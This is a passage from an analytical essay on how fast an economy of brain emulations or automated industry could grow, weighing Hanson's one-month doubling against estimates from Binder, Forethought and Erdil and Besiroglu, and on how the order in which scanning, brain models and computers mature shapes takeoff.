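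Land probably holds growth back much less than Hanson's exponents imply. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in output at under 5 per cent. If fixed resources have a share of 5 per cent and machines can supply everything else, growth settles at 20 times the rate of general technical progress. With progress of 1 per cent a year, growth would be 20 per cent even if computers got no cheaper relative to other goods. Hanson's exponents give 4.3 per cent in the same situation. His conclusion that flat hardware prices would leave growth almost normal therefore depends heavily on how strongly returns diminish.

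In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) tested the opposite case, with constant returns, no improvement in technology and no fall in hardware prices, so growth could come only from investing output in more machines and other capital. They estimated that a machine worker would cost about $15,000, based on computer prices at the time and a guess that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second. An economy that invested 20 per cent of its output would then grow by roughly 30 per cent a year.

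That estimate could easily be too high. If a brain needs ten times as much computation, the same formula gives growth of about 6 per cent, and Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth then looks unlikely at current prices. They also left out the cost of robot bodies and the chance that heavy demand would drive up the price of chips.

Wear and investment delays slow growth more here than in Hanson's model, because growth depends entirely on reinvestment. If capital loses 30 per cent of its value each year, the economy must invest about 40 per cent of its output to keep growing at 30 per cent. In a separate calculation, Erdil and Besiroglu found that investment delays of a few years could reduce growth to around 60 per cent of its rate without delays. They thought this effect small enough to ignore given the other uncertainties, but it would reduce 30 per cent growth to about 19 per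 cent.

They also estimated how far returns could diminish before explosive growth became impossible, if investment improves technology as well as adding capital. The exponents on the inputs that investment can increase would need to sum to more than about 0.68. Hanson's cautious exponents for these inputs sum to 0.77, so growth could keep accelerating if machines also did the research that improves general technology.

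In Hanson's model, growth depends on how fast hardware prices are falling, so it slows when they level off. With constant returns, growth depends on how expensive hardware is. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, halving the cost of a machine worker makes growth about 1.6 times as fast from then on. An em economy that had stopped improving its chips could therefore still grow very quickly if it could keep building factories to make more of them.

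## How fast computing hardware can multiply

Hanson's 1998 formula gives an em economy a doubling time of 18 months when he uses cautious numbers. In *The Age of Em* he settles on one month. He reached that figure by extrapolating from the history of economic growth and by estimating how long factories would take to build copies of themselves.

### Extrapolating from past eras

Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum divides the human past into three eras of roughly steady growth. Over about two million years of hunting and gathering, the population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling about every 250,000 years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. By Hanson's figures, farmers multiplied about 250 times as fast as foragers, and industry has grown 60 times as fast as farming. Each transition to faster growth took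 less time than one doubling in the previous era.

If the next change followed the same pattern, growth would speed up by a factor of between 60 and 250. Hanson concluded that the world economy would then double every week to every month, but dividing his doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives a slower range of about three weeks to three months. *The Age of Em* repeats the range of a week to a month, but Hanson was later more cautious. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition of roughly a decade, after which the economy may double "every few months or faster".

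The extrapolation rests on two well-attested transitions. Hanson suggests two earlier ones, at the start of animal life and at the appearance of the first protohumans, but he calls them very speculative. Even the forager growth rate comes from two rough population estimates and an assumption that growth between them was steady. He wrote that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, and also foolish to ignore the patterns there are. That seems fair. The two transitions show that growth has sped up enormously before, so another jump is possible in principle, but they are weak evidence of how large it would be. A 15-fold speed-up would bring the doubling time down to one year, and two past speed-ups that differ in size by a factor of four can hardly rule that out.

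They are even less informative about timing. Hanson counted nine doublings in the foraging era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial one, which would make the next transition overdue. If he instead compared the present era with the growth of animal brains, which doubled 16 times, the transition would come around 2075. Hanson wrote on his blog that the magazine had also made his opening too bold. The published version says to expect a change more dramatic than the industrial revolution, whereas his last draft said only that one "may" come.

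Past jumps in growth also don't show what would cause the next one, so Hanson argues by elimination. Most inventions, including writing, plastics and computers, left the growth rate of their era unchanged. Improving one small sector cannot change it much either, because the rest of the economy soon limits the gains. He estimated that even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of American output. Wages took about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for human labour is one of the few inventions that could affect enough of the economy to change its growth rate.

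Hanson thought that making workers in factories, instead of raising and educating them, could by itself double or quadruple growth rates. Falling computer prices would have to supply most of the rest of a 60-fold increase, and faster growth would in turn make those prices fall faster.

### A printer that prints itself

Hanson bases his other estimate on 3D printers that can print about half of their own components in about three days, which he cites in a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib. A printer could reproduce itself in a week if the other half took equally long, or in five weeks if it took ten times as long. Hanson concludes that today's manufacturing technology can reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months, and he uses one month as the doubling time for the rest of the book.

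The weak point is the half of the printer that it cannot make, which includes its motors and electronics. Making those takes a chip plant, a copper mine and a wire factory, which all have to multiply too. A printer also uses plastic and electricity that other industries supply. The time one machine takes to copy itself is therefore a lower limit on the time its whole supply chain would take, which could be far longer.

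### What faster minds can speed up

Hanson expects a typical em to run at about 1,000 times human speed. A team of such ems could get through a year of design work, supplier meetings and contract negotiations in about nine hours. Management would speed up in the same way, as long as the people and machines being managed could keep pace.

Physical work would not speed up with the ems' thinking. A silicon wafer has to go through its coating, exposure and etching steps in order, and each takes as long as the chemistry and equipment require. Concrete has to set, and crews have to dig mines and run power lines. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, writes in his series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) that most factories take one to two years to build, and that Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which is about as fast as anyone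 now builds a large plant. To an em running at 1,000 times human speed, those 168 days would feel like 460 years.

Suppose a hypothetical chip plant takes 30 months to complete, including six for design, permits and contracts. If ems did those six months of work instantly, the project would be a fifth shorter. Faster minds would therefore do little for growth, even in work that consists partly of thinking.

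Ems could still use their speed to redesign the slow steps. Hanson expects em builders to assemble cities quickly from modular units and to accept buildings and machines that wear out sooner, because durable equipment is a poor investment when the economy will soon be many times larger. An economy that doubles every month requires construction times of weeks. If a plant took six months to build, the economy would be 64 times as large by the time the plant opened, and most capital would be tied up in unfinished buildings.

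### Caplan's bottlenecks

Caplan called the monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". Besides the regulatory obstacles he raised elsewhere in his review, he expected shortages of key natural resources and good locations, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson treated the shortages, like the regulatory obstacles, as delays similar to those that the farming and industrial eras overcame. He wrote that his book is mainly about what happens after such delays. In a later summary of the dispute on the same blog, he wrote that Caplan seemed to accept that standard growth models predict far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers.

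Caplan replied that an economy doubling every month would have to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because faster change meets more obstacles. He was willing to give ems a 1 per cent chance of appearing within a century. If they did appear, he thought a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling was generous. He also accused Hanson of applying growth theory to a situation it was never designed to handle.

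The two men had different obstacles in mind. As Hanson says, a ban or a zoning dispute can delay the start of fast growth and then disappear. But every doubling of the economy needs another round of mines, power stations and factories, and if each round takes a year, growth stays slow whenever it starts. The farming and industrial transitions are also weaker precedents than Hanson suggests, because people had millennia to clear the obstacles to farming and centuries to clear those to industry.

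Caplan did not estimate how much any bottleneck would slow growth, and relied mainly on how improbable the claim sounded. That is a reasonable starting point for judging a claim that the economy could double every month. It gives much less reason to be confident that the growth rate could not even double, since some countries have already sustained the resulting rate of about 10 per cent a year for long periods.

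### How quickly industry could reproduce itself

Researchers have more recently tried to measure the recurring obstacles. They mostly study learned AI systems and robots, but ems raise the same physical question of how soon the stock of factories, machines and infrastructure could double if labour were cheap and plentiful.

A simple way to estimate how fast hardware can multiply is to compare what a factory is worth with what it makes. If a factory worth $1 billion produces $1 billion of new equipment a year, it can replace itself in a year. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, applies this method to American manufacturing. In 2022 the sector's physical capital was worth about twice the value it added that year, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. The true doubling time could be longer, because human labour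 makes up roughly half the cost of new capital and large factories take time to build. It could also be shorter, because automated plants could run day and night and better management by AI could raise their productivity two to four times. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year or less.

Forethought's second estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive as an average worker could do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would repay its price in five months. But that price applies only if the factory making the robot already exists. Doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories in weeks and recovering their cost almost at once. With these costs included, and with AI replacing the engineers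 and managers, this method also gives a doubling time of about a year. Forethought trusts this method less than the comparison of capital with output.

Both estimates leave out most of the supply chain. Binder includes it by using American input-output tables, in which government statisticians record what each industry buys from every other. For each industry, he adds how much equipment it needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. Each year's output then has three uses:

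output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + (growth rate × capital needed)

Suppose an economy has one industry, in which each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of inputs, wears out 10 cents of equipment and needs $1 of capital. The remaining 50 cents can buy new capital, so the economy grows by 50 per cent a year. Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries to find the mix that can grow fastest when they reinvest everything. Economists call this maximum rate the von Neumann growth rate. He adds two sectors to supply the labour. One makes robots that cost $30,000 and each do the work of about four full-time employees, and the other runs data centres.

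If these machines replaced every worker and plants kept their present hours, the economy would double in 1.2 years. Binder then allows for costlier mining and energy, a six-month delay before new buildings become useful, and a one-month delay for equipment. With these adjustments, the economy would double in 1.2 years if plants stopped only for maintenance and in nine months if they never stopped. These figures assume that nobody consumes more than is needed to keep production going. If owners spent part of the output on themselves, as a standard model of saving suggests, doubling would take about 2.2 years with maintenance stops and 1.2 years without them.

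Binder's figures conflict with *The Age of Em*. Hanson thought existing manufacturing technology could reproduce itself within weeks or months. In Binder's most favourable case, with free labour, no delays and every plant running 168 hours a week, the economy still takes six months to double. The 18 months from Hanson's 1998 formula fit these results much better than the one month in his book, although the formula and the input-output tables have almost nothing in common. Binder's growth rates for other rich economies are similar to those for the United States. However, his posts are not peer-reviewed, and he revised the growth rates downwards in May 2026. He also says he wrote the technical appendices with heavy AI assistance and they are less polished than the rest.

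### From a year to a month

Binder's calculations all hold technology fixed. Better technology could make Hanson's month achievable, and Forethought uses past rates of learning by doing to estimate roughly how quickly. Costs halve after about three doublings of production across the whole economy, but after only about a fifth of a doubling in computer chips. If a robot costs half as much to make, the number of robots can grow twice as fast, and Forethought expects this growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock.

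Suppose the robot stock takes a year to double at first, and its growth rate doubles after every three doublings. After a little over five years, the stock would have grown about 500-fold and would be doubling every six or seven weeks. Less than five months later, it would be 4,000 times its original size and doubling about every three weeks. Hanson's doubling time of one month falls between these two. On this account, monthly doubling is possible, but only after several years of very fast growth, in an economy whose factories look nothing like today's.

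Forethought suggests a minimum doubling time of days or weeks, based on how fast living things multiply. Fruit flies can double in number within days, and rats in about six weeks. But animals do not have to build power stations, and a commenter on LessWrong's copy of *The Industrial Explosion* argued that solar power would impose a longer minimum. A solar panel has to generate as much energy as was used to make it before it can supply energy for a second one. For a solar-powered economy to double every month, its panels would have to do this within about six weeks, even if the rest of the economy needed no energy.

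### Starting from today's economy

Today's industries are also in the wrong proportions for very fast growth. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, machinery would rise from 1.1 per cent of American output to 17 per cent, and construction from about 5 per cent to 20 per cent. In the second part of his series, Binder works out how long the change would take if consumption did not fall below its present level.

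Machine-building and metal production could double within months, because they start small and other industries could be redirected to supply them. Electricity and other utilities would be slowest, because they are already a large part of the economy and need a great deal of capital to expand. If half of output went into investment and new capital took half a year to become useful, utilities would need 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Raising investment above about 70 per cent of output would hardly help, because the industries that make machines could not expand fast enough to use the money.

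The number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within the first few years. For comparison, Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. That base is so small that the trend is weak evidence of what large factories could do. Industrial robot arms are a mature product, with about 570,000 made each year, and their output doubles only every eight years. But demand for them has never been as high as it would be for a machine able to replace any manual worker.

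### Ore, oil and power

Binder's figures suggest that most metals would not be a bottleneck, though Caplan expected natural resources to be one. As miners use up the best deposits, they have to process more rock for each tonne of metal. For copper, nickel, lead and zinc, Binder expects this to double or triple the capital that mining needs over the first several doublings of the economy. But metal mining is such a small part of the economy that this lowers the growth rate by only about two percentage points, from 79 per cent a year.

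Oil is a bigger problem. Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times today's size would largely exhaust the world's reserves. At Hanson's pace, the economy would reach that size in two months, so ems would have to replace oil almost as soon as growth sped up. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

If plants ran around the clock and new capital came into use at once, an economy that relied on fossil fuels would double in about 10 or 11 months. With nuclear power it would take about 17 months, and with solar panels and batteries about 18. The solar doubling time would be somewhat longer in practice, because Binder allowed only four hours of battery storage, which is too little for a reliable supply. A commenter pointed this out, and Binder agreed.

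Human labour could also remain scarce if machines failed at some essential task. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder answers that people released from other jobs could take over the tasks that remained. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This works better at his growth rate than at Hanson's. An economy that doubles every year takes more than four years to grow 20-fold, which leaves time to retrain people and automate the last tasks, while one that doubles every month takes only a little over four months.

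Critics have also questioned whether anyone would want so much output. One reader of the LessWrong version of Binder's first post asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that governments could spend without limit on an arms race. Binder makes a similar point about competition, since a country that reinvests everything soon outgrows one that reinvests half. He calculates that utilities could still double in under six years even if households consumed 80 per cent of output, before allowing for construction delays. The objection counts more against the claim that such growth will happen than against the claim that it could. The person who reposted Fin Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly said that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

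### Are computers the slow part?

Binder's fastest-growing economy devotes about 0.5 per cent of its output to data centres. If that is right, growth would be limited by machinery, buildings and electricity rather than by computers. The result depends on how much computation it takes to replace a worker. Binder uses the same figure as Erdil and Besiroglu, 10^15 operations per second, which means one server with eight AI chips can replace more than a hundred employees. However, the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

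An em would probably need more computation than a learned AI system, because its computer has to simulate the brain's cells, whereas a learned system only has to do the work. In Binder's central case, replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes about five cents' worth of data centre. If an em needed 1,000 times as much computation, the data centre would cost $50 per dollar of yearly wages, and an em paid an ordinary wage could not repay the cost of its hardware within 50 years. Binder accepts that costs 1,000 times higher could be a strong drag on growth, though he expects AI systems to get cheaper quickly. Ems could get cheaper only through cheaper hardware and modest savings in their models, so hardware prices would decide when an em economy could start. Once computers were cheap enough for ems to replace most workers, further growth would depend increasingly on the rest of industry.

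Chips could still limit growth because they are hard to make, whatever they cost. One LessWrong commenter expected leading-edge semiconductors to be the main bottleneck, since the industry is so complex and has such long lead times that money might not be enough to expand it quickly. Another suggested that the most advanced lithography machines would be difficult to multiply, while factories for older kinds of chip could grow much faster. A third cited computer memory as an example of what such a shortage looks like. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the economy's capital to limit its long-run growth, and that manufacturers could compensate for long lead times by building more capacity in advance. He also admitted that he had not examined the industry in detail, and that one of his broader sectors could contain a hidden bottleneck.

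Binder's reply holds for an economy that has already adjusted to fast growth. During the adjustment, a delay in one specialised industry can hold up everything that depends on it, and average figures for the whole electronics sector would not show the delay. Chipmaking could plausibly be such an industry, because a new plant needs equipment that only a few suppliers can make. Binder gives lead times of more than a year for specialised equipment in general.

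### How fast hardware multiplies now

Forethought estimates that the price-performance of AI chips doubles about every two years, the rate Hanson assumed for computers in 1998. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown much faster. In April 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues reported that it had been rising 2.5-fold a year, or doubling about every nine months.

Cheaper chips explain only part of this growth. If price-performance doubles every two years, a fixed budget buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year. For the computing power of the largest machines to grow 2.5-fold each year, spending on them must also rise nearly 1.8-fold each year. Over a decade, that would multiply spending about 300-fold, while a world economy that doubles every 15 years would grow by about 60 per cent. The largest machines may also have grown faster than the total stock of chips, because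 companies have gathered more of their chips in one place.

AI companies can expand this quickly because they buy from an economy much larger than themselves, where they can outbid other customers for existing chip plants, power stations and construction crews. An em economy could start the same way. The number of ems could double every few months, even if total output took years to double, as long as computers used only a small part of the world's industry. Once computers and the industries that supply them made up most of the economy, few other customers would be left to outbid, and ems could multiply faster than industry as a whole only to the extent that hardware kept getting cheaper.

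| What doubles | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Em economy, by extrapolation from past eras | 3 weeks to 3 months | Calculated from IEEE Spectrum |
| Em economy in *The Age of Em* | 1 month | Hanson, quoted on Econlib |
| Output of humanoid robots, 2025 | 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Automated economy, plants never stop | 9 months | Binder |
| Performance of the leading AI supercomputers | 9 months | Pilz and colleagues |
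| Robots, once they can build more robots | About 1 year | Forethought |
| Automated economy, plants stop for maintenance | 1.2 years | Binder |
| Economy in Hanson's 1998 formula | 18 months | Hanson |
| Price-performance of AI chips | About 2 years | Forethought |
| Utilities, first doubling after full automation | 4.3 years | Binder |
| World's robots, most recent doubling | 6 years | Forethought |
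| World economy | About 15 years | IEEE Spectrum |

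## Why it matters whether scanning, brain models or computers come last

Once ems exist, the supply of hardware limits how fast their economy can grow. How abruptly that economy starts depends on how much suitable hardware people already own when the first em works. An em requires scanning, brain models and computers, which are unlikely to mature in the same year. If computers mature last, the first em will take up nearly all the hardware its makers can afford. If scanning or brain models mature last, computers will keep getting cheaper in the meantime, and the makers could run many copies at once.

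### Three technologies and a range of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom set out what emulation requires in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a 2008 technical report. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, lists three technologies: scanning, translation (turning the scan into a working brain model) and simulation (the computers to run it). These largely match the requirements in Hanson's 2012 talk.

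The amount of computing an emulation needs depends on how detailed the brain model must be. One of the simplest models of a neuron treats the cell as a leaky store of electric charge that fires when the charge reaches a threshold. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a computer can run this model with 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. A Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the ions flowing through the cell's membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Modellers can also divide each cell into compartments and repeat the calculation for each one. Simulating individual atoms takes so much computing that it looks unrealistic even for a single neuron.

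The 2008 roadmap estimated the total for a whole human brain at several levels of detail. It also estimated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing, using one price trend for ordinary computers and another for supercomputers. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces three of the estimates:

| What the model includes | Operations per second | Affordable at ordinary computer prices | Affordable at supercomputer prices |
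|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that send spikes | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical behaviour within each cell | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Chemical reactions within each cell | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |

These dates imply that computing per dollar doubles about every two years for ordinary computers and about every year for supercomputers. On the slower trend, a project that had to model cell chemistry would wait 45 years longer than one that had to model only spikes. Nobody knows which level of detail is enough. The physicist Richard Jones, whose view the study guide mentions, argues that an emulation would have to include molecules and is therefore infeasible.

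### What happens on the first day

If computers come last, researchers already have a scan of a human brain and good models of its cells, and are waiting for a computer powerful enough to run the emulation. The first em then occupies one of the largest computers in the world, probably runs slower than a human thinks, and costs far more than it could earn. Anyone who follows hardware prices can estimate when ems will become cheap enough to employ.

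If scanning comes last, computers will already be cheap when the first brain is scanned, and the scan's owners can run many copies immediately. But these will all be copies of one person, and each additional person requires another expensive scan, so the em economy would start with very few clans.

If brain models come last, laboratories may already have stored scans of many people. Once someone discovers the missing facts about how cells behave, emulations of all those people could be running on existing computers within months. This order probably gives the least warning, because nobody can predict the date of a discovery from price trends.

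An invented example shows how much the delay matters. A project has $100 million to spend on hardware, the price of hardware halves every two years, and machines last five years. Year 0 is the first year in which the budget can buy enough hardware to run one em at human speed. The yearly costs below exclude interest and electricity.

| Emulation first works in | Hardware for one em | Copies on the first day | Yearly cost per em | Further wait until an em costs less than a $100,000 worker |
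|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $100 million | 1 | $20 million | 15 years |
| Year 10 | $3.1 million | 32 | $625,000 | 5 years |
| Year 20 | $98,000 | 1,024 | $20,000 | None |

In year 0 the project has a single em that costs 200 times as much as a skilled worker. No employer would want one, and everyone else has about 15 years to prepare. In year 20, a copy that did the work of a $100,000 employee would earn back the price of its hardware in about a year. Outside lenders would finance more copies, and the number of ems would soon depend on the world's stock of computers instead of one project's budget.

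A delay makes the first jump larger but does not speed up the growth that follows. Whichever of the three comes last, the same budget buys twice as many ems two years later, unless the ems speed up hardware research.

Hanson made a similar point in 1994, when he considered what would happen if politicians held emulation back. Computers would keep improving during the delay, so ems would be cheaper to copy and run fast when they arrived. He thought the transition might therefore be more sudden and would also be less equal. The first few ems could run very fast and gain a lot of experience before they had rivals, and billions of copies of a few dozen people might then fill almost every kind of job. He preferred to speed emulation up, because he also expected a sudden transition to carry a greater risk of military and social instability.

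He thought machines that assemble goods atom by atom would probably cause a smaller shock if they came late, because ordinary manufacturing would have improved by then. Cheaper computers do not reduce the shock from ems in the same way if brain models are missing. But this contrast holds only as long as ordinary software cannot do most human work. If AI systems took over that work first, late ems would enter an economy that already had cheap machine labour.

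A participant in the study guide's discussion gave another reason to expect a jump. People usually design a technology piece by piece, so it improves gradually, whereas emulation would copy a finished design from evolution. The participant compared this to picking the lock on an advanced civilisation's store of nanotechnology, where years of better lock-picking produce nothing until the lock opens. The comparison works best if scanning or brain models come last. If computers come last, hardly anyone will be able to afford to run emulations when they first become possible.

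### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) applies similar reasoning to AI in general. It starts with an argument that several AI researchers had used to predict human-level AI before 2060. The first premise is that hardware will keep improving exponentially, so computers with more processing power than a human brain will be cheap within several decades. The second is that somebody will probably write the software for human-level AI within about two decades of such computers becoming cheap.

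*Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's blog post summarising their conference talk, adds a third premise, that human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion. He found the hardware premise "pretty plausible" and the explosion premise "moderately plausible". Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, because people could build fast computers without knowing how to program human-level AI.

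To test that step, Shulman and Sandberg looked at how much AI had improved because of better hardware. Better hardware had clearly helped in chess, text processing and computer vision. It also let researchers use larger datasets, and the spread of computing drew more people into the field. But better software often brought larger gains. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

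They suggested that progress depends on steps that must happen in sequence. Important new algorithms are rare, and researchers often need the results of one experiment before they can design the next. So ten thousand people working for a year probably cannot match a thousand working for ten years.

Shulman and Sandberg argued that if hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need roughly the largest computer its makers can afford, leaving little capacity for copies. The intelligence explosion can then at first grow only about as fast as hardware improves. If software is the limit, computers will be much more powerful than one human-level system needs by the time somebody writes the program, so its makers can run many copies at once, or a much faster or larger version. A software optimist should therefore expect an early, gradual takeoff, and a pessimist should expect a late, sharp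 one. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth takeoff.

Their evidence is mainly about which kind of limit applies. The link between lateness and sharpness needs little more than hardware that keeps improving, so it survives even though the evidence has aged. In 2010, researchers had yet to discover how much large neural networks gain from extra computing. (These networks also leave a different kind of overhang, because training one takes far more hardware than running a copy.)

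Sandberg thought the same reasoning favored working harder on scanning and neuroscience now. Emulation might then arrive while hardware was still the limit, which would make the takeoff gradual. He warned that if neuroscience stalled, ems would come with the same overhang as late AI. The alternative was to slow the improvement of computer chips, which he doubted anyone would want to do.

### Richer projects and poorer ems

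A project can afford more computing if its budget grows, though Sandberg's post treats the amount it can afford as fixed by the hardware of the day. If the project in the example had $3.2 billion instead of $100 million, it could run its first em ten years earlier. That em would cost $640 million a year, and it would then take about 25 years for ems to become cheaper than a worker paid $100,000 a year. Budgets that grow before the first success therefore make an early takeoff even more gradual.

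Budgets that grow after the first success could have the opposite effect. If the first em used 1 per cent of the world's suitable computers, the owners of the rest could raise the number of ems 100-fold without building new chips. Few owners would do this while an em cost 200 times as much as a worker, although a government might for a military advantage. An early takeoff would be gradual mainly because early ems lose money, rather than because computers are scarce.

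The first ems may also not be good enough to employ. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report, expects the first human model to combine data from many individuals, so it would not preserve anyone's memories or personality. It could not be a copy of Hanson's contract lawyer, so someone would have to teach it law. That would be impossible if the model also left out plasticity, the changes in connections through which brains learn.

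The size of the overhang therefore depends on when an em first becomes good enough to employ. If computers are ready in year 0 but researchers spend another ten years correcting their ems, the project starts with 32 useful copies, just as it would after any other ten-year delay. Flawed ems would give some warning, since investors and governments could watch them improve. If the ems could do more jobs each year, a takeoff could be late and still fairly smooth, contrary to Sandberg's conclusion.

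Another exception is if hardware stops getting cheaper. If prices levelled off in year 10 of the example, the project would start with only 32 copies even if emulation arrived 50 years late.

### How far scanning has come

By late 2025, researchers had complete wiring maps, or connectomes, only for very small nervous systems. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* counts about ten for the worm *C. elegans*. For adult fruit flies, researchers had fully checked maps of a female brain and of a male brain and nerve cord. Several teams had imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish but were still correcting the tracing of the neurons. Schons expected one of these zebrafish maps to be finished in 2026. It covers a fish in which researchers had already recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons.

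Mammal brains are much harder to map. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre and contains about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. A human sample of about the same size is 0.00007 per cent of a whole brain. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, and experts had fully checked 104 of them when the team released the data.

The main expense has been checking the work of tracing software, which sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two together, leaving people to find the mistakes. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for checking. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough, though elsewhere in the same essay he puts the first mouse map in the low hundreds of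 millions.

Much of his optimism comes from PATHFINDER, a Google tool that reportedly lets people check neurons about 80 times as fast. That figure comes from a preprint, and the tool may work less well on other kinds of images. Another method, expansion microscopy, swells brain tissue until ordinary light microscopes can show individual synapses. It can also show which proteins are present, while electron microscopes reveal very little about them.

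Schons estimates, by scaling up from the mouse, that the first human map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. Hanson's estimate of em wages assumed that 1,000 scanned humans would compete for jobs. At $10 billion each, their scans would cost $10 trillion. Unless scanning gets much cheaper, an em economy would begin with far fewer people to copy.

### Why brain models are behind

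Researchers can record living brains to learn how each cell responds to its inputs, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings of *C. elegans* cover about half its neurons. The best recordings of mice cover about a million neurons, reading each one roughly 20 times a second. Reading every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce about 860,000 times as much data as those mouse recordings.

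The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* finds severe physical obstacles to recording a whole mammal brain in this way. Modellers would instead have to infer how a cell behaves from its shape, connections and molecules, which they do not yet know how to do. The report recommends learning the method on worms, flies and fish, where researchers can check predictions against the living animal.

Existing brain simulations are large but reproduce only limited behaviour. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a model based on the wiring of about 140,000 fruit fly neurons. When the researchers sent simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons, the model's activity resembled recordings from real flies. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain to prevent interference, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

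In the same year, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 GPUs (the chips also used for AI). They had no wiring map, so they guessed the connections from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed. Computers can already run a network with about as many neurons as a human brain, but nobody knows how to make it behave like a brain.

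### What one em would cost to run

Schons estimates that a human brain model with the simplest kind of neuron would need about 20,000 GPUs. Together they would have to hold one to three petabytes of data and perform about 10^19 operations a second, ten times the roadmap's lowest figure.

The memory estimate looks fairly solid. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* allows 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron for a mouse. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. An H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing one to three petabytes would take 12,500 to 37,500 of them. The newer Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so 3,500 to 10,400 would be enough.

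The speed estimate is much less certain. For a mouse brain, Schons gives 5 to 10 quadrillion operations a second, while the report he led gives about 0.1 quadrillion. To reach his figure for a human brain, each of the 20,000 GPUs would have to perform 500 trillion operations a second. Current chips can do that for the matrix arithmetic used in AI but not for general calculations, which a brain simulation needs a lot of. At their speed for general calculations, the model would need about 150,000 H100s. Better programs could reduce that number, for example by updating a connection only when a signal arrives.

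If a GPU costs $30,000 and lasts five years, the 20,000 needed to run one em cost $600 million, or $120 million a year before electricity. This is 1,200 times the pay of a $100,000 worker. Running the em more slowly would hardly reduce the number of GPUs needed when memory is the limit. Even ten million GPUs could run only 500 ems. So if somebody solved scanning and neuroscience tomorrow, computers would limit the number of ems and the takeoff would start slowly.

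Emulation is unlikely to arrive that soon. Schons suggests that a convincing mouse model might appear in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the human model could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

If hardware keeps halving in price every two years, an em that would cost $120 million a year to run in 2026 will cost about $60,000 a year in 2048. Computers would then become cheap enough for ems to compete with skilled workers at about the time Schons expects the first human brain model. If the model took another 20 years, an em would cost about $60 a year by the time it arrived, and the hardware overhang would be very large. Prices would fall this far only if memory, as well as processing, kept getting cheaper.

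Brain models now look most likely to come last, as Hanson assumed in 1994. Wiring maps are quickly getting cheaper, and a large industry improves computers whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain. But the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and nobody has a proven way to find out how the cells of a whole mammal brain behave.

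This order makes a late, sharp start the main possibility to plan for, but the order depends on simple models of neurons being good enough. If an em had to reproduce the electrical behaviour within each cell, it would need 10^22 operations a second by the roadmap's estimate, 1,000 times Schons's figure. Computers would then take about 20 more years to become cheap enough and could easily come last.

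## Whether emulated researchers could outrun their hardware

Hardware sets the pace of an em economy as long as em software barely improves. But ems could work on that software themselves. If emulated engineers found a way to run an em with half the computation, the same machines could run twice as many engineers, who might find the next improvement sooner.

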